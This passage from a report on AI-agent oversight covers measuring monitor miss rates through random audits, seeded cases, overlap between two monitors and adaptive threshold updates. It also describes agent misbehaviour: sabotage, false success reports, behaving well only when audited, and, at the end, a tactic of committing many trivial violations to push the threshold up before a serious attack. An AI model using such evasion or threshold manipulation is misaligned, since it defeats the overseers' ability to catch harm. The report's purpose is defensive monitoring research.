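Monitors also do worse on some kinds of material. Among the models that Quan and colleagues tested on every source, the four strongest caught hacks at a rate 25 to 28 percentage points lower in long sessions with tools than in other examples. Most monitors of AI agents have to read long sessions. The sources also differed in other ways, such as the kind of cheating, so length and tool use may not fully explain the gap.

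*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 3,010 examples, pairing each case of misbehaviour with a harmless counterpart. Models that missed less misbehaviour tended to raise more false alarms (correlation −0.54). Asking the models to quote evidence reduced misses on open violations, such as insecure code, but greatly increased false alarms. Asking for quotes helped little when a hint had subtly steered an answer, perhaps because no single sentence proved the hint's influence.

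They also trained a small model to recognise misbehaviour. After training on insecure code, its miss rate on new examples of insecure code fell from 59% to zero, with only 3% false alarms. But the model then missed 86% of programs written to exploit the test instead of solving the problem. Even after training on the full collection of examples, it missed 70% of unseen programs of this kind, compared with 49% before any training.

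A developer who trains a monitor on upheld flags could get the same result, with the monitor improving on the misbehaviour it already catches and getting worse at recognising the rest. The original result comes from one small model, and larger ones may generalise better. But *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) found a similar problem with detectors of prompt injection. After training on one benchmark, none of the detectors ranked the transcripts in another better than chance. A monitor trained on neither benchmark did transfer.

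According to the same study, test sets with equal numbers of attacks and harmless cases make monitors look far more precise than they would be in use. A monitor with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate has a precision of 95% on such a set, but 27% if only 2% of cases are attacks. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) found that between 39% and 58% of the alarms from widely used agent monitors were false. The share would be higher in a deployment where harm is rarer than in the test data.

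The paper proposes training a program to pick out false alarms, using transcripts that the monitor confidently rated safe as examples of harmless behaviour. This could save reviewers a great deal of time. But if the monitor confidently rates transcripts of some kind of sabotage as safe, those transcripts go into the training data as harmless, and the program may learn to discard the few alarms the monitor does raise about it.

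## How can a limited review budget reveal misses?

Reviewers can find a monitor's misses only by reading transcripts it didn't flag. They can't read them all, but they can read a random sample and estimate from it how many harmful transcripts the monitor missed. The statistics behind random audits are old and well understood. No AI developer appears to have published a miss rate measured this way on its own agents, so the evidence comes from mathematics, worked examples and comparable systems, including two at Netflix and Meta.

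### Weighting each miss

At θ = 3.0, the invented monitor flags about 29 of its 10,000 weekly items. Sixteen of the flagged items are harmful, and the monitor misses another 84 among the 9,971 items it doesn't flag. If reviewers checked 200 unflagged items chosen at random, they would find 1.7 misses on average, and in 18% of weeks they would find none.

Reviewers would find more misses just below the threshold. About 246 items score between 2.0 and 3.0, and 34 of those are harmful, so reviewing 100 of them would find about 14 misses. But the other 50 misses are among about 9,725 items that score below 2.0. A developer who audited only the items near the threshold would estimate 34 misses and a recall of 32%, twice the true figure, and repeating the same audit every week would not correct the estimate.

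The solution is to sample both groups at different rates and give each miss a weight:

estimated misses = Σ 1/π*ᵢ*

The sum covers the misses that reviewers find, and π*ᵢ* is the chance that the audit selects item *i*. If a harmful item has a one-in-four chance of selection, it counts as 4 when the audit selects it and as 0 otherwise, so on average it counts as 1. This works only if every unflagged item has some chance of selection.

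Recall then follows from the number of harmful items that the monitor caught:

estimated recall = caught / (caught + estimated misses)

The number caught comes from reviewers' verdicts on the flags, so a log of dismissals isn't enough even with a perfect audit.

### One week with 700 reviews

Suppose reviewers can check 700 unflagged items a week, and the developer assigns 100 reviews to the items just below θ and 600 to the rest. The table shows a typical week.

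| Score | Unflagged items | Reviewed | Misses found | Each counts as | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 to 3.0 | 246 | 100 | 14 | 2.46 | 34 |
| Below 2.0 | 9,725 | 600 | 3 | 16.2 | 49 |
| Total | 9,971 | 700 | 17 | | 83 |

The estimate of 83 is very close to the true 84, and it gives a recall of 16 out of 99, or 16%. But the result depends heavily on the three misses in the second row. If reviewers had happened to find two or four, the total would have changed by 16. The standard error combines the uncertainty from both groups:

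SE = √ Σ *N*²(1 − *n*/*N*) × *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*

For each group, *N* is the number of items, *n* the number reviewed and *p* the share of reviewed items that were misses. Here the standard error is about 28, so a rough 95% range is 28 to 138 misses, or a recall of 36% down to 10%.

That range relies on a bell-curve approximation, which is unreliable with only three finds in a group. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, avoid the approximation by calculating an exact upper limit for each group and adding the limits together. In this example, their method gives an upper limit of about 200 misses, so recall could be as low as 7%.

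Even so, a developer who had set θ to catch half of all harmful items would learn from one week's audit that it no longer did. If the traffic stayed the same, four weeks of audits would halve the standard error and narrow the recall range to about 13% to 22%.

At ten minutes an item, the audit's 700 reviews take about 117 hours, or three people working full time for a week, while the 29 flags take about five hours. A developer could instead spread the 700 reviews over a month's traffic. The monthly estimate of recall would be about as precise as the weekly one, because its precision depends mostly on how many items reviewers read and very little on how many there are. But a sudden change would take longer to show up.

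### How much the scores help

A uniform random sample would need about 940 reviews to match the precision of these 700. Splitting the lower group in two at a score of 1.0 and allocating the reviews optimally across the groups would cut the standard error from 28 to about 23.

The monitor's scores don't have to be accurate for this to work. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) groups a model's answers by how confident the model was, and notes that the confidence serves only to form the groups. The estimate is valid because answers are sampled randomly within each group and then weighted. If a monitor's scores were worthless, the audit would be less precise, but its estimate would still be right on average.

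The savings from targeting reviews can be modest. In the calculations of *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026), sampling groups at different rates reduced human reviews by at most 12.9%. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) found that concentrating reviews on tasks where automated judges disagreed did not automatically beat a simpler method that combined the judges' verdicts with a random sample.

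A developer can also let the chance of selection rise smoothly with the score, as Pinterest does when it samples posts for its prevalence estimates. Dobi and colleagues add a small constant to every post's risk score so that even the safest-looking posts can be selected. They also warn against relying on the scores too heavily. If a harmful item with a one-in-2,000 chance of selection were sampled, it alone would add 2,000 misses to the estimate.

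### When reviewers find nothing

If reviewers check *n* random unflagged items and find no misses, the true miss rate may still be above zero. By the rule of three, they can be 95% confident that it is at most 3/*n*, provided *n* is above 30. If a share *p* of unflagged items were harmful, the chance of finding none would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication.

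When the audit of 200 items finds nothing, as happens in 18% of weeks, the limit is 1.5%, or about 150 misses among the 9,971 unflagged items. The developer can then conclude only that recall is probably above 10%.

A clean audit is more informative when the target items are common. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give the example of a filter that passes 30,000 of 100,000 sentences to human readers. The readers check 300 of the rejected sentences and find none relevant, and check 500 of the passed sentences and find 100 relevant. Recall is then at least 85%, because the filter must have caught thousands of relevant sentences. The invented monitor catches only 16 harmful items, so 300 clean reviews would guarantee only that its recall is at least 14%.

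Showing that the monitor missed very few items takes many reviews. To show with 95% confidence that it missed fewer than ten, reviewers would have to check about 2,600 of the 9,971 items and find no misses. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that any method needs reviews on this scale unless it makes assumptions about where the misses are. Even an audit that chose each item based on earlier answers would need about 900 reviews on average if it had to be right 95% of the time and succeed in 95% of the cases where there were no misses.

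At the largest companies, a small audit can't rule out a large number of misses. If Anthropic's reviewers used all of their roughly 50 weekly reviews on random unflagged transcripts, they would check 2,600 in a year. If they found nothing harmful, the harmful share could still be as high as about 0.12%. On a platform that produces 50 million transcripts a week, that would be almost 58,000 harmful transcripts every week.

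### Planting known cases

Seeded test items, such as Apollo's synthetic attacks, are known cases that a developer places in the traffic. They take much less work than an audit because nobody has to review them. If the invented monitor flagged 16 of 100 seeded items, the developer would estimate its recall at 16%, with a 95% range of about 9% to 25%, which is narrower than the range from 700 reviews.

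The estimate is wrong if the seeded items don't resemble the real ones. If the seeded items were a little more blatant, with an average score of 3 instead of 2, the monitor would flag half of them, and the developer would believe that recall was 50%. Adding more seeded items would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't correct this error.

Misses found in a random audit are a good basis for seeded items because they come from real traffic and the monitor has already failed on them once. A developer could reword them or move them to different tasks and measure how many of the variants the monitor misses. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show how to put an upper limit on the share of such variants missed, but the limit applies only to variants produced by the developer's chosen method, not to kinds of sabotage that nobody thought to plant.

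### Two monitors and their overlap

Ecologists estimate how many animals live in an area by catching some, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many of the next catch have marks. This is called capture–recapture. A developer can do the same with two monitors by having reviewers judge everything that either one flags:

estimated total = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of harmful items each monitor caught, and *m* is the number both caught. Suppose the first monitor catches 16 and the second catches 50, including 8 of the same items. The second monitor caught half of the first one's 16, so it probably caught about half of all harmful items, and the estimated total is 16 × 50 / 8 = 100.

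The calculation assumes that the monitors succeed and fail independently. In practice, both will probably catch the obvious cases and miss the subtle ones. If they had caught 14 of the same items instead of 8, the estimated total would be 57, and the first monitor's recall would appear to be 28% instead of 16%.

In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), two different language models reviewed documents that contained 150 known errors. One found 56 and the other found 64, and both found 35 of the same errors. Capture–recapture would have estimated a total of 102 errors, about a third too low.

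The estimate can also be too high. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes an attempt to count citations by searching for labels and, separately, for names. An author needs only one of the two to cite something, so the searches found few of the same citations and the estimate was too high. Two monitors that specialised in different kinds of misbehaviour would also flag few of the same cases, which would inflate the estimate in the same way.

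The closest test on AI agents is Theodoro's *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026). He estimated the total number of an agent's actions, harmful or not, when the logs were incomplete. In the main test, he replayed recorded sessions and made two kinds of log lose records by shutting down the relays that delivered them. He then compared the logs with a different kind of evidence, the final state of the system that the agents had changed. The estimate's 95% range contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 runs. When he used only the two logs, the range contained the true number in just 10 runs, because the same outages had removed actions from both.

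Theodoro excluded another 23 runs, most of them from around a time when the test laptop had gone to sleep or was on battery power. Counting all 23 as failures would reduce the success rate from 97% to 90%, still far better than without the final state. The method can also fail without warning. When he simulated losses that were a fifth more common for actions that left no trace in the final state, the range contained the true number only 19% of the time, although it was hardly wider than before.

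A second monitor is therefore most useful if it works differently from the first, for instance by checking what an agent has changed instead of reading its transcript. Different methods can help even on the same transcripts. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compared how well a small trained classifier and a language model spotted agents that wrongly reported success. Their scores correlated at only 0.41, and they caught partly different failures. Because the scores were still correlated, capture–recapture would probably underestimate the total number of failures.

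### A stronger model reads first

A developer could also have a stronger model check every unflagged item and send the suspicious ones to reviewers. If it sent 80% of the invented monitor's misses and 2% of the harmless items, reviewers would get about 265 items and find 67 misses among them.

The remaining 17 misses would be among the 9,706 items that the model cleared. If the developer stopped there, they would be assuming that the stronger model misses nothing. With a budget of 700 reviews, reviewers could use the other 435 to check a random sample of the cleared items. This would reduce the standard error from 28 to about 19 for the same amount of human work.

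The random sample matters most when the stronger model has the same blind spots as the monitor. If the stronger model recognised only 20% of the monitor's misses, reviewers would find 17 misses among the items it sent them, and the monitor's recall would appear to be 48%. Reviewers would find about three more misses in the random sample of cleared items. Counting each of those as 20 misses would bring the recall estimate back to roughly the right level.

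Language models often share blind spots. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) gave three language models 84 cases that one automated judge had confidently gotten wrong. The models repeated the judge's error in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected.

Some researchers use a model's verdicts on every item and correct for its known error rates, as in the correction for labelling errors described earlier. This works badly if the model is weak. According to *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), when the model is right only 60% of the time, the standard correction gives a range about ten times as wide as the best alternatives do. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes a case in which corrected estimates indicated with high confidence that the worse of two models was better.

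*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) warns that error rates measured on one agent's transcripts can't in general be applied to another's. A developer would therefore need a new sample of human labels whenever the agents changed substantially. The paper also recommends auditing a random sample with known selection probabilities, so a stronger model can reduce the number of human reviews but can't replace them.

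### Audits at Netflix and Meta

Some companies already audit automated judges regularly, though not for sabotage. At Netflix, a language model checks short explanations of why the service recommends a film or show. During trials, the company sampled about 300 of these explanations each week, according to *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026). The sample included explanations that the judge had approved at once, approved after revision or rejected, with extra weight on new titles. At least three people rated each explanation, and the majority verdict counted as correct.

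Netflix compares the judge with its own raters instead of a fixed target. An alert goes off if the judge's agreement with the majority falls more than two standard deviations below a typical rater's. If a week's sample is unusually hard, the raters disagree more and the limit loosens. The judge stayed within the limit throughout a five-week trial. But this rule tests whether the judge is about as good as people, so it would not reveal problems that most of the raters also overlooked.

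*Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes how Meta audits the LLM judges that assess its customer-service agents. The first human reviewer does not see the judge's verdict. If the two disagree, a more skilled reviewer sees both verdicts and decides. Meta also places conversations with known answers in reviewers' queues without telling them which ones.

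The judges had been in use for over a year, and the measures of their individual parts looked acceptable. But the first audit against carefully checked labels showed that they were no better than chance at detecting failures caused by the agent's own limitations. Luo and Gao measure this as recall minus the false-positive rate, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one no better than chance. The score rose from −0.022 in the first audit to 0.55 over repeated audits, but Meta was also changing its guidelines and training its reviewers during that time, so the audits may not account for all of the improvement.

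In Meta's procedure, if the judge and the first reviewer agree, their verdict becomes the final label. That saves work, but if both overlook a problem, nobody else is likely to look at it. This weakness matters more for AI monitoring.

### When auditors miss things too

The main objection to audits is that reviewers may not recognise harm when they see it. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) reported that human auditors had an AUROC of 0.59 and fully identified 17% of sabotages, while Claude Fable 5.1 had an AUROC of 0.73 and fully identified 32%.

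An auditor who overlooks harmful items makes the monitor look better than it is. The next table assumes that reviewers correctly judge the items the hypothetical monitor flagged, which tend to be more blatant, but recognise only some of the harmful items it missed.

| Share of misses that auditors recognise | Estimated misses | Estimated miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 84 | 84% |
| 80% | 67 | 81% |
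| 50% | 42 | 72% |
| 20% | 17 | 52% |

If auditors were equally bad at judging flagged and unflagged items, their errors would cancel out in the miss rate. If they recognised half of each, the developer would count 8 caught and 42 missed, and the estimated miss rate would still be 84%. But the monitor's misses are probably harder for people to recognise too, so the estimate will usually be too low.

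Auditors can also mistake harmless items for harmful ones, which raises the estimate. If they did this with 0.5% of the 600 low-scoring items, they would add three false finds, each counting as 16 misses. A second reviewer can easily catch these errors by rechecking every find, since there are only about 20 a week. Correcting overlooked harm takes much more work, because someone would have to reread the 680 or so items that the first reviewer passed.

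Another option is to measure how much auditors overlook and adjust for it. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that if auditors recognise at least a share *s* of harmful items, dividing the upper limit on misses by *s* keeps the limit valid. For the clean audit of 200 items, a limit of 150 misses becomes 300 if auditors might recognise only half of the harmful items.

An ordinary sample can't give a reliable estimate of *s*. In an example from Jarmak's *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a sample of 100 items contains only two defects, so overlooking one changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. A developer therefore has to measure auditors on seeded items, and will overestimate *s* if those items are easier to recognise than real misses.

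An audit in which second readers check the reviewers' finds is better evidence that a monitor misses harm than that it doesn't. If reviewers find 17 harmful items that the monitor let through, and second readers agree, the monitor missed them. If reviewers find none, the monitor may have improved, or the harm may have become too subtle for the reviewers to notice either.

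## How can a threshold be updated from partial feedback?

If an audit shows that a monitor misses 84% of harmful items, the developer will probably want to lower θ. How far depends on what the developer wants θ to achieve. Some statistical methods keep adjusting a threshold until its long-run error rate reaches a chosen target. The evidence for them is mostly mathematical proofs and experiments on other kinds of data, such as share prices and medical images. The few tests on AI outputs used stored examples, not live monitoring.

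### Four targets, four thresholds

A developer can choose a threshold θ that caps the miss rate, caps the false-positive rate, fixes the number of flags, or minimises total cost. The table shows the θ for each target for the invented monitor, which scores 10,000 items a week, 100 of them harmful. Total cost is based on an assumed $20 of reviewer time per false positive and $1,000 per miss.

| Target | θ | Flags a week | Miss rate | Weekly cost |
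|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miss at most 20% of harmful items | 1.16 | 1,301 | 20% | $44,000 |
| Flag at most 1% of harmless items | 2.33 | 136 | 63% | $65,000 |
| Flag 275 items | 2.00 | 275 | 50% | $55,000 |
| Lowest total cost | 1.34 | 964 | 26% | $43,000 |

The last row is only as accurate as the guess about what a miss costs. If a miss cost $10,000, the cheapest θ would be 0.19, with about 4,300 flags a week.

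Two of these targets may be impossible to meet together. Keeping the miss rate to 20% takes 1,301 flags a week, so no threshold can do it with only 275 reviews. The developer would need more reviewers or a better monitor that gave harmful items an average score of about 2.9 instead of 2. *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (2026), which studies when a safety monitor should consult a model that costs more to run, treats the two limits as separate problems. A developer can set the budget and get the best performance it allows, or set the performance and find the smallest budget that achieves it.

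Monitors that meet the same cap on false positives can also have very different miss rates. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that warns when an AI agent's task is likely to fail. With its threshold set for a false-alarm rate of 10%, average recall ranged from 56% to 93%, depending on the benchmark.

The developer also has to decide what counts as one item, such as a single action or a whole task. Gao calculates that a 5% false-positive rate on each action becomes 40% on a harmless task with ten independent actions, since any one of them can trigger a false alarm.

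### Setting the threshold once

If a developer has labelled examples that resemble future traffic, one calculation is enough. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, use a method called conformal risk control. To cap the false-positive rate at ε, the developer scores *n* harmless examples and picks the lowest θ at which the number flagged, *k*, satisfies

(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ ε

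With 999 examples and a cap of 1%, θ can flag at most nine of them. The developer can cap misses the same way, using harmful examples.

Schirmer and colleagues tested this method on language models' solutions to maths problems and on harmful conversations, and the false-alarm rate stayed within its cap. The method caught close to 100% of harmful conversations when the scoring model was trained for that kind of data, but less than 80% with a general-purpose model.

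This is direct evidence about monitoring AI outputs, but the guarantee assumes that the examples and the later traffic come from the same source, so it no longer holds once the agents change.

### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, dropped that assumption by adjusting continually. Their method was designed for prediction sets, which are ranges or lists of answers that should contain the true one, say, 90% of the time. A close variant moves a threshold directly. For a monitor with a target miss rate α, the update after each harmful item would be

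θ ← θ + γ(α − err)

Here err is 1 if the monitor missed the item and 0 if it flagged it, and γ is the step size. If α is 20% and γ is 0.1, each catch raises θ by 0.02 and each miss lowers it by 0.08. Suppose θ starts at 2.0 and three harmful items arrive:

1. The first scores 1.7, so the monitor misses it. θ becomes 2.0 + 0.1 × (0.2 − 1) = 1.92.
2. The second scores 2.4, so the monitor flags it. θ becomes 1.92 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 1.94.
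3. The third scores 1.9, another miss. θ becomes 1.94 − 0.08 = 1.86.

Four catches cancel one miss, so θ settles only when one harmful item in five gets through. The guarantee comes from adding up the updates. After *T* harmful items,

average miss rate − α = (θ at the start − θ at the end) / (γ*T*)

If θ has fallen from 2.0 to 1.2 after 1,000 harmful items, the average miss rate was 20% + 0.8/100, or 20.8%. This is arithmetic, so it holds however the traffic behaved. θ also stays within limits, because when it is below every score, no harmful items are missed and it rises again.

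Gibbs and Candès tested their method on the volatility of 12 stocks, and it performed well on all of them. A fixed rule failed badly on some, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. They used a small step size, 0.005, because larger steps, though they adapt faster, make the results more erratic.

The guarantee covers only the average miss rate. A monitor that flagged everything for four weeks and nothing in the fifth would also average about 20%.

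### When labels come only from flags

The update requires information about misses. If labels arrive only for flagged items, every labelled harmful item is a catch, so every update raises θ. With the invented monitor and perfect reviewers, θ would rise from 2.0 to about 2.7 in the first week, and recall would fall from 50% to 24%. The miss rate would keep rising towards 100%, even though the method is meant to bring it down to 20%.

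This problem arises only when a developer wants to cap misses. A developer who wants to cap false positives can treat nearly every unflagged item as harmless, and one who wants a fixed number of flags needs no labels.

*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) proves a related limit for programs that either release a language model's output or hold it back. If such a program learns about errors only in the outputs it releases, and the data can change in any way, it can't guarantee that those errors will stay below a target unless it releases nothing. A monitor with one-sided feedback gets even less information than such a program.

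Random audits repair the update if the developer knows each item's chance of review. Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, divide each step by that chance, *p*:

θ ← θ + (γ/*p*)(α − err), for reviewed harmful items only

Suppose reviewers check every flag and audit a random tenth of the other items, and γ is now 0.01. At θ = 2.0, the 50 harmful items caught in a week raise θ by 0.002 each, or 0.1 in total. The audit finds about five of the week's 50 misses, and each lowers θ by 0.08 instead of 0.008, or about 0.4 in total. The net change is about −0.3, the same as if reviewers had labelled everything.

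Without the division, the five misses would lower θ by only 0.04, so θ would rise overall and settle where the monitor misses 71% of harmful items.

However, rare labels cause large jumps in θ. At a review chance of one in 100, a single miss would lower θ by 0.8. Zhao and colleagues had similar trouble when they predicted Amazon's share price with only 10% of the labels. Large step sizes produced very wide prediction ranges, while smaller ones produced narrow ranges that still contained the true price about as often as intended.

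### Learning only whether a choice worked

In *Efficient Online Conformal Selection with Limited Feedback*, Gollapudi, Kollias and colleagues (2026) study a program that repeatedly chooses a set of options and pays for them. For example, a ride-sharing service chooses which drivers to ask about a trip. The service learns whether one of those drivers took the job and what asking them cost, but not what would have happened if it had chosen differently. The program's goal is to succeed in a share φ of rounds at the lowest possible cost.

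The program keeps a number λ that sets how much it will pay for success, and updates it after every round:

λ ← λ + η(φ − *Y*)

*Y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, so failures make the program choose larger sets. If λ reaches an upper limit Λ, the program chooses everything, which always succeeds. If λ falls to zero, it chooses nothing. In between, it picks the set that minimizes estimated cost minus λ times the estimated chance of success, using optimistic estimates for sets it has rarely tried.

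Over any *L* rounds after a short start-up phase, the success rate is within

(Λ + 2η) / (η*L*)

of φ, whatever the data do. With φ at 80% and a maximum cost of 1 per round, Λ is 5. Over 10,000 rounds with η = 0.01, the margin is 5 percentage points. Over a million rounds with η = 0.001, it is half a point.

A second guarantee, which does require stable data, limits regret, the extra spending compared with the best policy for someone who knew in advance how the data behave. With a fixed list of *n* options, regret over *T* rounds grows roughly like √(*nT*). For a threshold that can take any value in a range, it grows like *T*^(2/3), or about 10,000 over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms.

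Older methods stop λ at its limit. Gollapudi and colleagues show that this discards failures the program still has to make up for. They tested the old and new versions on CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 categories, with a target of including the correct category in 80% of the lists returned. At first the correct category was always among a classifier's top five guesses. Then the researchers switched to images for which only a list of all 100 categories would include the correct one. The old version kept returning short lists and missed the target for a long time, while the new one soon returned all 100 categories often enough to get back to 80%.

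Gollapudi and colleagues did not test the method on AI monitoring, where it would be hard to apply for two reasons. First, a developer doesn't know when sabotage went unflagged, unlike a ride-sharing service, which knows when nobody took the job. Second, choosing everything would mean reviewing all 10,000 items, and the budget allows only 275 reviews.

### Reviewing one cell in ten

Zhang, Huang and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Annotation with Randomized Expert Review*, deal with the missing labels more directly. An AI model labels the cells in images of human tissue, and a pathologist has time to check only some of them. The method, called CARED, works through batches of about 500 cells:

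1. For each cell, the program lists every type whose score is above that type's current cutoff.
2. If the list has one entry, the program accepts it as the label. If the list is empty, it accepts the highest-scoring type. Cells with longer lists wait for a person to choose.
3. An expert labels a random 10% of the whole batch, including cells for which the program was about to accept a label.
4. The program uses the expert's labels to move each type's cutoff, with the same kind of update as adaptive conformal inference.

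The program draws the sample only after making its lists, and every cell has the same chance of selection, so on average the sample has the same error rate as the batch. Zhang and colleagues prove that the share of lists that omit the true cell type approaches the target in the long run. This holds for each cell type and for the cells nobody reviewed, even if the images keep changing.

The researchers tested CARED on about 315,000 cells from pancreas, lung and ovary tissue, with a 10% error target. They used labels derived from gene activity in place of an expert's answers. Error rates approached 10% in most cases, and up to 70% of the lung cells needed no human review. For comparison, they also set the cutoffs once from ten random batches of pancreas cells and did not update them. Over 200 repetitions, the final error rates with fixed cutoffs varied widely around 10%, while CARED's stayed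 close to it.

The guarantee is weaker than it may sound because it limits wrong labels to a share of all unreviewed cells. If the program automatically labelled only 20% of those cells, half of its labels could be wrong without exceeding a 10% limit.

Nobody appears to have tested CARED on AI monitoring either, but its random sample would be easy to use there. The main difficulty is that harm is rare. CARED's errors converged more slowly for rare cell types, and even for endocrine cells, which made up 2% of the pancreas sample, it received about 200 expert labels. A 10% audit of the invented monitor's traffic would find ten harmful items a week, so it would take 20 weeks to find 200. If one item in 10,000 were harmful, the same audit would find one every ten weeks.

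### A test on safety prompts

*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) reports the test closest to AI monitoring. The program it tests either makes a decision about an item or requests its label, never both, so it gets no feedback on its own decisions. It requests labels at random, at a rate of about one divided by the cube root of the total number of items. For 1,000 items, that is about one in 10.

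The experiments used stored prompts to chatbots, each labeled either safe or as one of 13 categories of risk. Some prompts were disguised to get past a safeguard. The underlying classifier was 79% accurate on plain prompts but only 59% accurate on disguised ones. The program asked for about 5% of the labels. In one test on the disguised prompts, it narrowed the 14 possible labels to about three on average, and its list contained the correct label for 72% of prompts, counting every prompt it asked about as a failure. The proven minimum for that test was about 48%.

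Adaptive conformal inference, which received every label, did better by a margin that Skalse and colleagues call surprisingly small. But the experiment used prompts, which are much shorter than agents' transcripts, and its stored labels were available immediately.

### A procedure for updating θ

These results and the earlier findings about dismissals and audits suggest a procedure that a developer could use now, though no published study appears to have tested all of it on a live monitor.

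1. Keep dismissals out of the training labels unless the reviewer recorded a reason. If many flags have no verdict, someone should review a random sample of them, because otherwise the monitor appears to catch less than it does.

2. Reserve a fixed share of reviews for random audits, and record each item's chance of selection before the draw. Without a reserved share, a busy week of flags would use up the audit's time, and a busy week may be when the traffic is changing.

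3. Keep a reference set of known harmful and harmless transcripts, and score it again every week. If those scores change, the monitor has changed. If they don't, but the audit finds more misses, the traffic has probably changed. The two call for different responses, and *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) accordingly treats collecting labels, restoring an earlier version and retraining as separate options. Nobody should tune the monitor on the reference set, or it will stop being a fair test.

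4. Limit each change. In the earlier audit at θ = 3.0, the estimated miss rate was 84%. With a target of 50% and a step size of 0.5, the update would be 0.5 × (0.50 − 0.84) = −0.17. If the developer allows at most 0.1 a week, θ moves to 2.9, and flags rise from 29 to about 37.

5. Test the new threshold alongside the old one. Only items that score between the two get different treatment, so reviewers can concentrate on those. Lowering θ from 2.0 to 1.9 would add about 63 flags a week, four of them harmful. Raising θ is easier to test, because reviewers already see the items that the monitor would stop flagging.

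The fourth step leaves 0.07 of the change unused. Carrying it over to the next week preserves the long-run average, which is also why Gollapudi and colleagues let λ pass its limit. But the carried amounts add up and would later push θ lower than current traffic requires, to make up for old misses. The extra flags wouldn't undo past sabotage, so a developer who cares about the miss rate from now on may reasonably discard the remainder and give up the formal guarantee.

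The procedure may also set a threshold that produces more flags than reviewers can read. A person should then decide whether to hire more reviewers, restrict what the agents can do, or accept more misses. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) makes a related proposal for fraud checks, in which the decision to automate depends on fresh audit evidence and the reviewers' workload.

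### Where the guarantees break

Rare harms break the assumption that labelled harmful items keep arriving. Suppose θ can vary over a range of 5 and γ is 0.01. Even if reviewers labelled everything, it would take 5,000 harmful items to guarantee an average miss rate within 10 percentage points of the target. That is about a year at 100 harmful items a week, and 96 years at one a week. A larger γ reduces the number of items needed but makes θ move further after every miss. The average miss rate is also the wrong target if one miss could be catastrophic.

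Delayed discovery violates the assumption that each label arrives before the next decision. *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization* (2026) warns that delays can make the updates overshoot. Suppose θ needs to fall from 3.0 to 2.0, the developer lowers it by 0.1 a week, and audit results take four weeks. θ will reach about 1.6 before the results show that 2.0 was low enough, and reviewers will get 608 flags a week instead of the 275 they would get at 2.0.

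Threshold updates can tolerate some delay in labels. In *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026), allowing labels to arrive up to *D* rounds late multiplies the main terms in the error limit by *D*, and the method discards any that arrive later. *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (2026) adds that a system may lose some items because it can't track all those awaiting labels. For an AI monitor, losing the labels that take longest to arrive would introduce a bias, because well-hidden sabotage probably takes longest to discover. Misses discovered by accident have no known probability of selection, so they don't belong in the weighted update, but they are good additions to the reference set.

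Reviewer error breaks the assumption that err is correct. *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback* (2026) points out that the usual guarantee depends critically on exact feedback. *Exploring the Noise Robustness of Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) reports that random errors can push the result in either direction. Auditors probably overlook harm more often than they see it where there is none. If they recognise every harmful item the monitor flagged but only half of those it missed, an update with a 20% target will settle at a true miss rate of 33% and a recorded one of 20%.

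When traffic changes, a threshold set once no longer meets its target, and Gollapudi and colleagues' guarantee on cost no longer holds. Adaptive updates still reach the target on average, but doing so can mean flagging a large share of all items. Suppose the invented monitor is at θ = 1.16, with a miss rate of 20%, when the harmful behaviour becomes subtler and its average score falls from 2 to 1. The miss rate jumps to 56%. To get back to 20%, θ has to fall to 0.16, where the monitor flags about 4,400 of its 10,000 items, so the developer needs a better monitor.

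An AI whose behaviour responds to monitoring is the hardest case. Skalse and colleagues assume that the stream of items is fixed in advance, so an opponent may know the program in detail but can't react to what it does along the way. CARED lets each batch depend on the results of earlier audits. In one test, Zhang and colleagues chose the next region of tissue according to where past errors were furthest from the target. But CARED still requires that a batch not depend on which of its items the audit will select. An agent that could tell when it was being audited, and behaved well only then, would break that condition.

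An agent could also manipulate θ without breaking any condition. With a target miss rate of 20% and γ = 0.01, every caught violation raises θ by 0.002. An agent could commit 500 blatant but trivial violations to raise θ by a full point, then attempt something serious that the old threshold would have caught. The average miss rate would stay on target because the 500 catches count towards it. This could also happen unintentionally, for instance if a new model is careless about small rules.

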